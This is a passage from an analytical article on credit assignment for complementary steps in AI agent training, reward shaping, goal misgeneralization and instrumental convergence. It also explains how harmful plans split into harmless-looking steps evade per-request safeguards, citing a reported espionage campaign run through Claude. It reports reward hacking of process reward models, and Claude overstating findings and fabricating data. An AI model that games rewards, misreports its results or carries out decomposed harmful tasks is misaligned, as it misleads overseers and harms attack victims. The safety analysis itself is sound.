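In step 2, HCAPO divides by the average as a shortcut, whereas the proper hindsight ratio divides by each action's usual probability. In the attempt with the key, the plant and the code, a model that judged perfectly and knew that the box opened would assign a probability of 1 to the key and the code and still 0.9 to the watering. The proper ratios are 10, 1 and 10, but HCAPO's are 1.03, 0.93 and 1.03. HCAPO ranks the steps correctly here but gives them nearly equal ratios. It could also favour a routine step that the model would take whatever the outcome.

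HCAPO does little for useful steps in failed attempts. A failed attempt has a reward of 0, so the product in step 3 is also 0, however useful the agent's step was. In successful attempts, HCAPO removes any negative hindsight credit as a precaution, so a useless step keeps its full GRPO credit.

In tests by Tan and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO had a higher success rate than GRPO on both WebShop (73.8% against 66.1%) and ALFWorld (91.4% against 77.6%). Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised HCAPO's ALFWorld rate to 96.9%. However, in a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, GiGPO did better than the basic version of HCAPO on both benchmarks, with 82.0% on WebShop and 93.8% on ALFWorld.

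Self-Credit uses a more explicit judgement to train agents that search through documents to answer difficult questions. When an agent's working text becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and lists the few earlier turns it judges decisive. Yin and colleagues compare these citations across the group of attempts. In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally has its credit multiplied by 1.5. The factor rises to 2.5 if matching turns are cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, but the credit is unchanged if a matching turn is also cited in a failed attempt. Early in training, a turn gets extra negative credit if it is cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones.

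These rules suit steps that help or harm by themselves. In the strongbox example, successful attempts would cite both the key and the code, but failed attempts might also cite the key. The code would then get a factor of 2.5 and the key a factor of 1. Before the agent's first success, the key might appear only in failures, although GRPO gives no credit in a group without a success. In a later group whose only success didn't cite the key, the key could get the extra penalty.

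Yin and colleagues assume that turns contribute independently to the outcome, but acknowledge that this is an approximation. Opening a document depends on the search that found it, and a late turn may succeed only because of evidence found earlier. Comparing whole sequences of turns would avoid the assumption, but they expect that such sequences would rarely match.

### Results on the benchmarks

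The table gives success rates, or accuracy for Self-Credit, in per cent. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of questions that require several searches in a fixed collection of documents.

| Method | Model size | Benchmark | GRPO | Strongest other method compared | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphHCA | 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 71.1 | 91.0 (GraphGPO) | 95.7 |
| GraphHCA | 1.5 billion | WebShop | 64.1 | 81.3 (GraphGPO) | 81.3 |
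| GraphHCA | 7 billion | ALFWorld | 73.4 | 94.1 (GraphGPO) | 96.9 |
| AdaStep | 7 billion | ALFWorld | 80.5 | 94.8 (HGPO) | 97.7 |
| AdaStep | 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1 | 78.5 (HGPO) | 82.4 |
| GACA | 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 72.8 | 94.9 (HGPO) | 96.9 |
| Self-Credit | 8 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.7 | 32.1 (ECHO) | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | 32 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 33.3 | 41.4 (ECHO) | 47.0 |

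GraphGPO credits steps that shorten the path to success. HGPO refines GiGPO by also considering earlier steps, and ECHO credits the turns that a successful agent chose to keep in its memory.

The gains over GRPO are large in every row, but the gains over other step-level methods are much smaller, and on WebShop the smaller GraphHCA model ties with GraphGPO. Figures from different papers aren't comparable, since GRPO's result on ALFWorld with 7-billion-parameter models ranges from 73.4% to 80.5% in these studies. The GraphHCA, AdaStep and Self-Credit results are averages over three random seeds. GACA's figure comes from one trained model, tested at its best point in training, while the GRPO and HGPO figures it is compared with come from other papers. BrowseComp-Plus has only 83 questions here, so the 5.6-point lead at 32 billion parameters is fewer than five questions.

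### Steps that pay only when another step reads them

Some of an agent's steps change only its memory. Writing down the code and later looking for the note achieve nothing without each other, and they may be hundreds of steps apart. *Memory-R2* (2026) focuses on assigning credit fairly in agents with memory.

Methods that compare states can miss such steps. GraphHCA merges identical states of the environment. If the agent writes a note while looking at a shop page, the page stays the same, so the step leads from a state back to itself. The ratio of success chances is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, even if success later depends on the note. The derivation misses this case because it assumes that the chance of success depends only on the environment's current state. GACA also matches steps by what the agent observes, so it can group steps taken with a note and steps taken without one.

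Including the memory's contents in the state would solve this, but two agents seldom write exactly the same note, so few states would match. GiGPO would then have little to compare, and GraphHCA gives no step credit for a state that occurs only once.

Self-Credit automatically gives extra credit to every summary in a successful attempt, and to the final answer, without matching the notes. The agent's citations also link a late success directly to an early turn, so the credit doesn't fade with distance. But a poor summary gets as much credit as a good one if the attempt succeeded for other reasons, and a good summary in a failed attempt gets the same negative credit as an ordinary turn.

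The citations give some information about which turns were useful. Yin and colleagues compared them with the searches that had found a document containing the answer, using the F1 score, which combines the share of citations that were correct and the share of correct turns that were cited. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.1%, compared with 41.4% for citing every turn and 32.6% for citing turns at random. Accuracy fell from 40.6% to 32.5% when training used random citations instead of the agent's own.

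### Shapley values in language-model training

The Shapley value divides a joint result equally between the key and the code, so it seems suited to complementary steps. *SCAR* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to write answers that score highly with a second model, which predicts human preferences. SCAR divides an answer into units, calculates each unit's Shapley value, and gives the model that value as a reward when it completes the unit. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the original reward these rewards replace.

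The shares add up to the original reward, which fits *SCAR*'s theorem that the best policy stays the same. But relying on a share can still lead to the wrong decision, as it did for the person deciding whether to buy a key for 40. If the code costs 40, a learner that already has the key and credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward would calculate the value of buying the code as 30 − 40 = −10. The purchase really earns 60 − 40 = 20. Keeping half of the original reward at the end would raise the learner's value to 15 + 30 − 40 = 5.

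These shares also would not help an agent that gets the key and then stops. That attempt is worth 0, so the key's share is 0. If the code follows the key 10% of the time, the key's average share is only 3.

Other studies divide credit among candidate answers or models instead of steps in a plan. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) has a model write several candidate answers and divides the reward for the set among them. The Shapley value suits this case because the candidates have no order. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) discusses the Shapley value as a way to trace the result of a system of several language models back to each model.

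### Higher success rates and correct credit

These studies give good evidence that step-level credit raises success rates, but much weaker evidence that complementary steps get the right credit, because success can rise for other reasons.

In Self-Guide, a method from *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. Training adds these assessments into one score for the attempt, so every step gets the same credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Guide still reached 95.3% success on ALFWorld, compared with 83.6% for GRPO and about the same as several step-level methods. Most of the gain came from writing the assessments, which raised success to 92.2% before they counted as rewards.

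Some experiments test the credit more directly. Shuffling GACA's surprise scores among the steps of each attempt reduced success on ALFWorld from 96.9% to 88.5%, below the 93.1% of the best fixed mixture, so it matters which steps get more step-level credit. But this tests the weights in the mixture, not whether the key and the code get the right amounts of credit.

For 3,666 groups of WebShop steps, the AdaStep study compared its step credits with advantages estimated from separate attempts. AdaStep's credits had a smaller average squared error than those from GiGPO or a fixed weight. This is the best evidence here that a method credits steps more accurately, though the average covers all steps and could hide large errors for the few that depend on each other.

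GraphHCA's results are also suggestive for ALFWorld tasks in which the agent has to find and place two objects, and placing only one earns nothing. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA's success rate on these tasks was 95.8%, compared with 86.6% for the best competitor and 51.6% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, however, its lead over the best competitor was less than one percentage point.

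A better test would use a task where researchers control how the steps combine, such as the strongbox. They would pause training at several points and run many continuations from the same situation, with and without each step. This would give the correct credit for each step under the current policy. They could then compare it with the credit each method assigns, looking at successful and failed attempts separately.

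They would then change the other steps but not the key. If the agent takes each step with a probability of 0.1, the correct advantage of the key is 0.09. This rises to 0.90 if the agent always gets the code once it has the key, and falls from 0.09 to 0.045 if a locksmith opens the box in a random half of all attempts. The advantage of watering the plant should be 0 in every case. If a method understates the key's advantage in the first case but still trains a successful agent, that would show that training can succeed even when credit is assigned incorrectly.

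The researchers could test a note in the agent's memory by deleting it just before the agent would read it and measuring how far success falls. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents on long tasks and those used to evaluate them may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. Deleting the note avoids this problem because it measures the note's effect without using another model to rate how useful the note looks.

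## Can an agent come to want such a step for its own sake?

One person may want the key because the code will follow, while another may simply want keys. Both get the key when the box is shut and the code is available, but only the second still wants it once it can no longer help open the box. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an everyday example, in which people who want chocolate don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone.

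| Situation | Wants the key only for the prize | Also wants keys for their own sake |
|---|---|---|
| The code is unobtainable | leaves the key | gets the key |
| The box is already open | leaves the key | gets the key |
| A second, identical key is on offer | ignores it | takes it |
| The key costs the only copy of the code | refuses | may accept |

These tests work only if the person knows the situation. Someone who hasn't heard that the box is open will keep looking for the key, whatever their reason for wanting it. Saying that a trained agent "wants" a reward means only that its choices seem to aim at it, and implies nothing about whether the agent has feelings.

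### Rewarding a step directly

An agent that rarely completes a plan rarely gets any reward to learn from, so designers often add a reward for an intermediate step. This practice, called reward shaping, can give the agent a reason to take the step without finishing the plan.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

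Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. Their solution gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be higher for states closer to the goal. In the notation of *Inverse RL*, the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Suppose γ is 1, meaning no discounting, and the agent goes round a loop from a to b to c and back to a. The added rewards are

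[Φ(b) − Φ(a)] + [Φ(c) − Φ(b)] + [Φ(a) − Φ(c)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero for a loop of any length. The bicycle agent would have lost on one side of the circle what it gained on the other.

In the strongbox example, suppose that steps carry no penalty and the agent can put the key down and pick it up again. One designer gives a bonus of 5 for every pickup. Another uses a potential of 5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the attempt ends. With the potential, the agent gains 5 when it picks up the key and loses 5 when it puts the key down, uses it or leaves with it.

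| What the agent does | Original reward | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| gets the key and the code | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| gets the key and leaves | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| picks up the key and puts it down 20 times | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The discounted added rewards for an attempt sum to −Φ(starting state) if the potential Φ is 0 at the end. The agent can't change this amount, so the best policy stays the same.

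*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, unless one knows more about the task, any change to the rewards other than rescaling them or adding a potential-based bonus can make a worse policy look best in some tasks. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may do this. Suppose the key and the code cost 10 each, and the shop has the code on only 15% of days. Buying the key is then worth 50 × 0.15 − 10 = −2.5. A bonus of 5 raises this to 2.5, so the agent buys a key that it should not buy. With the potential, the agent gets 5 for buying the key but later loses the 5, so the value remains −2.5.

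Wiewiora explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these added rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't get them but starts with higher estimates for states with a higher potential. The potential may therefore give an agent a high initial estimate for holding the key, but the agent will lower that estimate if the code never follows.

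### A small reward for the means

The harm from rewarding a step directly depends on whether the agent can keep collecting the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a task with three states. An ordinary state gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. It leads to a preparatory state, which gives a reward of −1 per time step and leads to the goal state. The goal state gives a large reward and returns the agent to the ordinary state. The agent can also stay in the preparatory state indefinitely.

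Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 60 and the agent needs 100 time steps on average to leave the ordinary state. A full round takes 102 time steps and yields a total reward of 59, or about 0.58 per time step. Staying in the preparatory state forever yields −1 per time step, the worst possible result.

Suppose the designers mistakenly give the preparatory state a reward of 1. Staying there then appears to earn 1 per step, while a full round appears to earn only 61/102, or about 0.60, per step. The best policy under the mistaken reward therefore never reaches the goal. Any reward above about 0.6 for the preparatory state, only 1% of the reward for the goal, has this effect.

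Designers can make this mistake without choosing to reward the step. Many AI systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short records of behaviour. A person may prefer a record that ends with the agent holding the key because they expect the code to follow. The usual learning method assumes that the choice reflects only what happened in the record, so it assigns reward to holding the key. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single moves from the same state, with enough data the learned reward for each state equals its future value plus a constant. Longer records produce a mixture of reward and future value, which can be just as harmful.

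In the three-state task, such a reward does more than guide the agent, because the agent receives the state's future value again at every time step it stays there. Shaping merely guides the agent. The same value would make a good potential for shaping, because the agent would receive it on entering the state and give it back on leaving.

The theorem about small mistakes covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay at the means. A strongbox that gives a reward once for a single key and then ends the attempt would not have this problem.

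### Keys and chests

An agent can also pursue a step too far when its designers have rewarded only the final goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in a maze with keys and chests. The agent collects a key by reaching it. If the agent reaches a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens and one key is used up. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so keys and chests are complements.

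Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display and left the remaining chests shut.

The agent could still find its way through the maze. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They describe its apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent may have learned this goal because finding keys gives more frequent signs of progress than opening chests and was correlated with reward during training.

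The keys' marginal contributions may be another part of the explanation. In the training mazes, each additional key let the agent open another chest, so it had little need to learn that a key's value depends on how many chests are left. Only the test mazes contained keys with a marginal contribution of 0.

The experiment doesn't show whether the agent valued keys or had merely learned a routine that used to work. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain the behaviour in their experiments. But the difference matters little in practice if the agent keeps leaving chests shut while it pursues keys.

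*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same kind of maze and defines a true goal, which rewards only opening chests, and a proxy goal, which also rewards collecting keys. The attempt ends once the agent has opened as many chests as the keys allow, or after 128 time steps. Suppose each rewarded object is worth 1 point. With 3 keys and 10 chests, both goals favour collecting three keys and opening three chests, though the proxy favours getting the keys somewhat earlier. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent scores 13 points under the proxy if it collects every key before opening the last chest, but only 6 if it collects just three keys. The true goal gives 3 points either way and favours the quicker route. Designers therefore need mazes with more keys than chests to tell the two goals apart.

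More varied training can help. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. But in a maze where the reward was always near the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the area where the reward could appear was quite large. Including a few mazes with surplus keys in training might therefore be enough, but these results don't guarantee it.

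### Exploited rewards for reasoning steps

Designers often reward a language model's intermediate steps with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a written solution. These steps are usually complementary, since a correct line of algebra doesn't solve a problem unless the other lines complete the argument.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used only such scores to train a small language model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trained models scored above 0.9 on the process reward, but fewer than 4% of their answers were correct. About 43% of the increase in reward came from changes in style.

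The two families of process reward model in the study failed in different ways. Skywork estimates the chance of success at each step, and a solution gets the score of its last step. The model trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but flawed arguments. Qwen looks for the first error, and a solution gets the score of its worst step. The model trained on Qwen's scores wrote very little, which avoided errors but didn't solve the problems.

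Taking the worst score makes sense when every step is necessary, since one wrong line can ruin a proof. It also made Qwen's scores harder to inflate in a separate test, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 words or word fragments that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 with the smaller Skywork model, but fell from 0.66 to 0.44 with Qwen. However, the worst-step rule doesn't check whether the steps together are enough to reach the goal. For example, a person who gets the right key and then stops has made no error but hasn't opened the box.

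Qwen also tended to keep its scores high when Tiwari and colleagues paired a solution with an unrelated question. It gave too little weight to whether the steps helped answer the question. Skywork usually lowered its scores for these mismatches, but was worse at penalising false assumptions inserted into the reasoning.

One remedy is to make the reward for a step depend on the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a program-writing method that rewards good reasoning only if the program passes its tests. In the strongbox example, the agent would get the bonus for the key only if the box opens. It then couldn't earn reward by collecting keys alone, but it would also get no bonus for getting the key in a failed attempt, when a step reward would help it most.

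Better learning methods may not solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of simple grid worlds for testing safety, using language-model agents. Reinforcement learning didn't correct the agents' exploitation of flawed rewards, and the study suggests that better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough. This is plausible, because such methods help an agent earn more of whatever reward it has, including a reward for useless keys.

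### Are instrumental goals friendlier than final ones?

In these examples, the agent pursues a step without regard to the rest of the plan. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a goal that stays part of a larger plan is friendlier than a final goal.

Suppose a person's only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and they have run out of cocoa. They don't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but they do mind if it melts while they are out buying cocoa, because the cocoa is no use without an oven. Getting cocoa therefore comes with the unstated condition that they not wreck the other things the cake needs.

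Wentworth and Lorell extend the example to a restaurant. The chefs don't know what future customers will order, so a chef baking one cake has reason not to waste ingredients or break tools, and to leave the eggs where the others can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish, so a chef who cares about the restaurant will keep them available to the others.

This behaviour resembles corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest building a system with no final goal, only goals that are restrained in the way subgoals are. They hope that many different plans impose similar restraints, so that such a system would avoid obstructing most other agents, whatever their final goals.

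A common objection is that the chefs cooperate because they all work for the same restaurant. Wentworth and Lorell admit that a chef who cares only about the restaurant might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. One critic predicted that a system without final goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. Wentworth answered that the system would do so only where this didn't interfere with a wide range of other goals. But this restraint protects only what many plans need, and another critic pointed out that the restraints that keep a kitchen working do little to keep it liveable for cockroaches.

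The source of the restraints is also unclear. A cook can ask whether a shortcut would spoil the cake, but a system without a final goal has nothing to check its actions against. It would need general rules, such as making only small, reversible changes. One critic found the idea promising but expected such rules to have loopholes or prevent useful work. A corrigible system could ask its operator about doubtful cases, but a system that merely respects common subgoals might not have one.

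Other plans require obstructing people. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops the other chefs from cooking, even though they all share the same goal. In law enforcement and war, one side often succeeds by making the other side's plan fail.

Wentworth and Lorell are right about an agent that judges each step by its effect on the whole plan. But their examples don't show that training produces such agents, and the keys-and-chests agent didn't behave like one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest training a system to solve many tasks alongside copies of itself or other systems, to see whether it learns the restraint of a good chef.

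### Resources that complement many plans

If a hundred boxes each require the same key and a different code, the key alone opens none of them, but anyone who wants to open one needs it. Money, tools and computing power are similar because they complement the other steps in many different plans. An observer can therefore expect them to be useful to an agent without knowing the agent's goal.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same means, including surviving, keeping their goals, improving their thinking, developing better technology and gaining resources. This idea is called instrumental convergence. If Anyone Builds It's *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* makes a similar prediction, although it describes a superintelligence's final goals as hard to foresee. Bostrom concluded that creating a superintelligent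 machine would by default end in existential catastrophe, partly because humans might threaten its plans and are made of useful material.

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this argument fails to distinguish between a resource being useful to have and it being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become a billionaire would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, the master key is useful for every box, but it may not be worth its price to someone who will probably never get a code.

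One reply is that a superintelligence could get resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, which Bostrom's argument treats as unpredictable.

Gallow then tests the argument by giving an agent random desires. Every way the world could turn out gets a random degree of desirability, independent of all the others. For any two acts in a single decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is acquiring resources. When the agent has more than two acts or makes several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases:

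- toward acts that leave less to chance
- toward acts that allow more choices later
- toward keeping its present desires, at least in many simple cases

The bias toward later choices comes closest to a bias toward resources. Suppose an agent can take only one of five prizes, offered one a day. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the five, it has only a one-in-five chance of taking the first, so it will probably wait.

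But Gallow shows that an agent can have more possible choices without being safer or more powerful. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias toward options that leave more choices for later favours Russian roulette. Gallow finds no general bias toward resources, and concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

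Other philosophers question further parts of the argument. Gallow thinks the most plausible item on Bostrom's list is keeping one's desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and argues that neither an account based on probability nor one based on fit supports the dangerous kind of convergence.

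Gallow's result depends on an agent's desires being independent from one possible world to the next. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible instead ranks every world by a single quantity, and more metal would help it in many of them. Random sampling almost never produces a goal like this. Gallow's criticism therefore works well against an argument from unpredictable goals, but it applies less to agents that people train to produce large amounts of something. Gallow also calls for empirical research on what desires AI systems are likely to have.

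Training can also lead an agent to gather too much of a resource even if the agent never reasons about what is useful for many goals. The keys-and-chests agent learned in mazes where keys were always scarce, and it kept collecting them when they were no longer scarce.

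## Why can steps that each look harmless make up a harmful plan?

A plan can do serious harm even if none of its steps does any harm alone. Suppose a thief wants the prize in the strongbox and no locksmith is available. The thief gets nothing with only the key or only the code, but with both, the thief gains 60 and the owner loses 60.

### A harm that requires a combination

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition for AI systems. In what they call a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful aim h into requests q₁ to qₖ that meet two conditions:

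- all the requests together accomplish h
- no single request accomplishes h

A decomposed harmful plan meets both conditions, and each of its steps would also look harmless on its own. This third requirement doesn't follow from the other two, because writing a ransom note doesn't accomplish a kidnapping but doesn't look harmless either. Pramod and colleagues use simulated plans of three to thirteen requests, and in many of them the agent does something plainly harmful, such as obtaining passwords, several requests before the harm is complete. A safeguard that judged each step separately could catch some of those plans.

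The two conditions also allow superfluous steps, such as watering a plant between getting the key and getting the code.

The key and the code are complements here, as they were for the original strongbox, but together they produce a loss instead of a gain. Every entry in the owner's table of worths has a minus sign, so their interaction term is −60 instead of +60. The term is negative only because the table records a loss, not because either step can replace the other. If we count harm as a positive number, the term is +60 again.

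### Why judging one step at a time fails

A step-level check is a safeguard that judges each request or action without regard to the others. Suppose one clerk gives out keys and another gives out codes, and neither knows what the other's customers ask for. If the first clerk assumes that customers don't have the code, a key adds no harm, so the clerk gives one to everyone who asks, including the thief. If the clerk assumes that they already have the code, a key adds 60 to the harm, so the clerk refuses everyone, including the owner.

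The clerk could instead multiply 60 by the chance that the customer will get the code and use it to steal. But a clerk who knows nothing else about the customers has to use the same average chance for all of them. The owner and the thief ask for the same key, so a rule based only on the request gives them both the same result.

Making a filter more or less strict doesn't solve this. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured a filter that estimates the probability that a single request is harmful. Stricter settings let fewer harmful requests through but refused more legitimate ones. The filter's average estimate was 0.98 for one set of harmful requests, 0.87 for a harder set and 0.14 for a set of legitimate ones, so it could tell many of them apart. But when a harmful plan is split into steps, a request that serves the plan can be identical to an innocent one. The filter then gives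 both the same estimate, and no threshold can separate them.

### Ten steps that are each weak evidence

Suppose 1 in 10,000 tasks is harmful, and every harmful task includes the same ten steps. Each step also appears in half of all innocent tasks, independently of the other nine. Each step is therefore twice as likely in a harmful task as in an innocent one. The table shows what happens in 10 million tasks.

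| Tasks counted | Harmful | Innocent | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| all tasks | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| tasks with one particular step | 1,000 | 4,999,500 | 0.02% |
| tasks with all ten steps | 1,000 | about 9,765 | 9.3% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same results. It multiplies the odds of harm by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence in a harmful task divided by its probability in an innocent one. A step that is twice as likely in a harmful task doubles the odds, and ten such steps, if independent, multiply them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

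Since the plan needs all ten steps, a check could stop it by blocking any one of them, but blocking even one step would also block half of all innocent tasks. If the check blocked all ten steps, only about 1 in 1,024 innocent tasks would get through.

This argument holds only if every step is common in innocent tasks. If one of the ten steps appeared in only 1 in 100,000 innocent tasks, blocking it would stop all 1,000 harmful tasks and only about 100 innocent ones. Checking each step separately would then work well, unless the person could replace the blocked step with another, as a thief without a key could hire a dishonest locksmith.

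The rarity of harmful tasks also matters. If half of all tasks were harmful, one of these steps would raise the probability of harm from 50% to 67%, and all ten would raise it to 99.9%. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so the share of alarms that are correct on a benchmark is a poor estimate of the share in actual use.

The 9% figure also assumes that the steps are independent in innocent work. Suppose instead that innocent people who take one of the steps always take all ten, because the steps belong to an ordinary job. All ten would then appear together in half of innocent tasks, and only 0.02% of the tasks containing all ten would be harmful, still the same share as for a single step. Anyone who treated the steps as ten separate pieces of evidence would suspect these people for no good reason.

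### Two steps that are evidence only together

In the ten-step example, a check could add up the evidence from each step, but this doesn't always work. Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 tasks is harmful, but that there are many kinds of harmful task. Among harmful tasks, 1 in 1,000 uses both the key and the code, and the rest use neither. Among innocent tasks, 1 in 1,000 uses the key and 1 in 1,000 uses the code, independently. The next table covers 10 billion tasks.

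| Tasks counted | Harmful | Innocent | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| all tasks | 1,000,000 | 9,999,000,000 | 0.01% |
| tasks with the key | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| tasks with the code | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| tasks with both | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9.1% |

The key and the code are each equally common in harmful and innocent tasks, so learning that someone has one of them doesn't change the probability of harm. But having both is 1,000 times more likely in a harmful task than in an innocent one.

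Statisticians often score evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because the scores for independent pieces of evidence can then be added to get the total. In the ten-step example, each step scores log 2, and the ten scores correctly add up to log 1,024. Here the key and the code each score log 1 = 0, so their sum is 0. The correct score for the pair is log 1,000, all of which comes from the interaction between the two steps.

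One might object that a check could give the key and the code one point each and raise an alarm at two points. This would work for a single pair, but only because whoever assigned the points already knew that the pair was dangerous. It fails once there is a second strongbox with its own key and code. Suppose the check should raise an alarm for key 1 with code 1 and for key 2 with code 2, but not for key 1 with code 2 or key 2 with code 1, since those combinations open nothing. If the alarm level is t, the scores must satisfy

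key 1 + code 1 ≥ t and key 2 + code 2 ≥ t

key 1 + code 2 < t and key 2 + code 1 < t

Adding the two conditions on the first line gives a total of at least 2t for the four scores, but adding the two on the second line gives a total of less than 2t for the same scores. No scores can satisfy all four conditions, so the check has to depend on which steps occur together.

Steps can therefore cause harm only in combination even when each one is separate evidence of it. The ten steps in the earlier example achieve nothing unless the person takes all of them, yet each makes harm a little more likely, and adding their scores gives the correct total. In the example of the key and the code, neither step causes harm or is evidence of it without the other.

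Even the full combination leaves a lot of doubt, because a 9% probability of harm means about ten innocent tasks for every harmful one. That may justify a closer look but hardly justifies treating everyone as a thief. Pramod and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the probability of harm is near 0 based on the latest message alone, but near 1 based on that message and everything before it. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 99% requires evidence about a million times likelier in a harmful task than in an innocent one. Twenty independent steps like those in the first example would be enough, but two often aren't. The owner of the box also needs both the key and the code, and if owners often ask for both, the pair is much weaker evidence of theft.

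### Where harmful combinations come from

These calculations don't depend on why the steps occur together. In AI systems, a harmful combination can arise in at least three ways:

- A person splits a harmful task and asks for the parts separately, like a thief who asks one clerk for the key and another for the code.
- An agent plans across steps. Someone asks it for a document, and it finds out that the document is in another person's strongbox and gets the key and the code.
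- Training on outcomes produces the combination without anyone intending it. An agent gets a reward for each valuable item it brings back, some attempts happen to include both the key and the code, and training makes those actions more likely.

In the first case, a person has a harmful aim but may not reveal it to the system. In the second, the person's request is innocent, and the agent introduces the harmful part of the plan. In the third, there may be no harmful aim in the request or in anything the agent writes, because the reward is enough to select the combination of steps.

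### A divided espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a person splitting a task. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

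The attackers' software divided the operation into technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and kept track of the campaign as a whole. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the instances did their parts without access to the wider malicious context. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to intrusion.

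Pramod and colleagues formally describe how a plan can run across several agents without any single agent's record containing the whole harm, even though the combined records do. Someone who reads everything one agent did may therefore see no more of the harm than the clerk who gives out keys.

How the campaign was detected also supports the argument against step-level checks. Anthropic reports that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which is a property of the whole campaign, not of any one task.

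The case is strong evidence that people divide harmful work in this way, but weaker evidence about how much the division helped them, because the report doesn't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effects of the attackers' other methods. The report is also Anthropic's own account and covers only the use of Claude.

Such plans are also fragile because they fail if any necessary step fails. If a plan has ten necessary steps and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 35% of the time. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its results.

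Later reports show more use of AI across whole attacks, though not necessarily more splitting of plans into separate steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, argues that using AI across all stages of a cyberattack poses a greater risk than using it only to write attack programs. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) described attackers who let AI agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions. In at least one case, an agent turned newly released software fixes into working attacks without a person's involvement. An attacker who hands an entire stage to an agent may not be hiding the purpose of each step from it, so these cases don't show how often attackers split harmful plans into harmless-looking steps.

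### Agents that plan across steps

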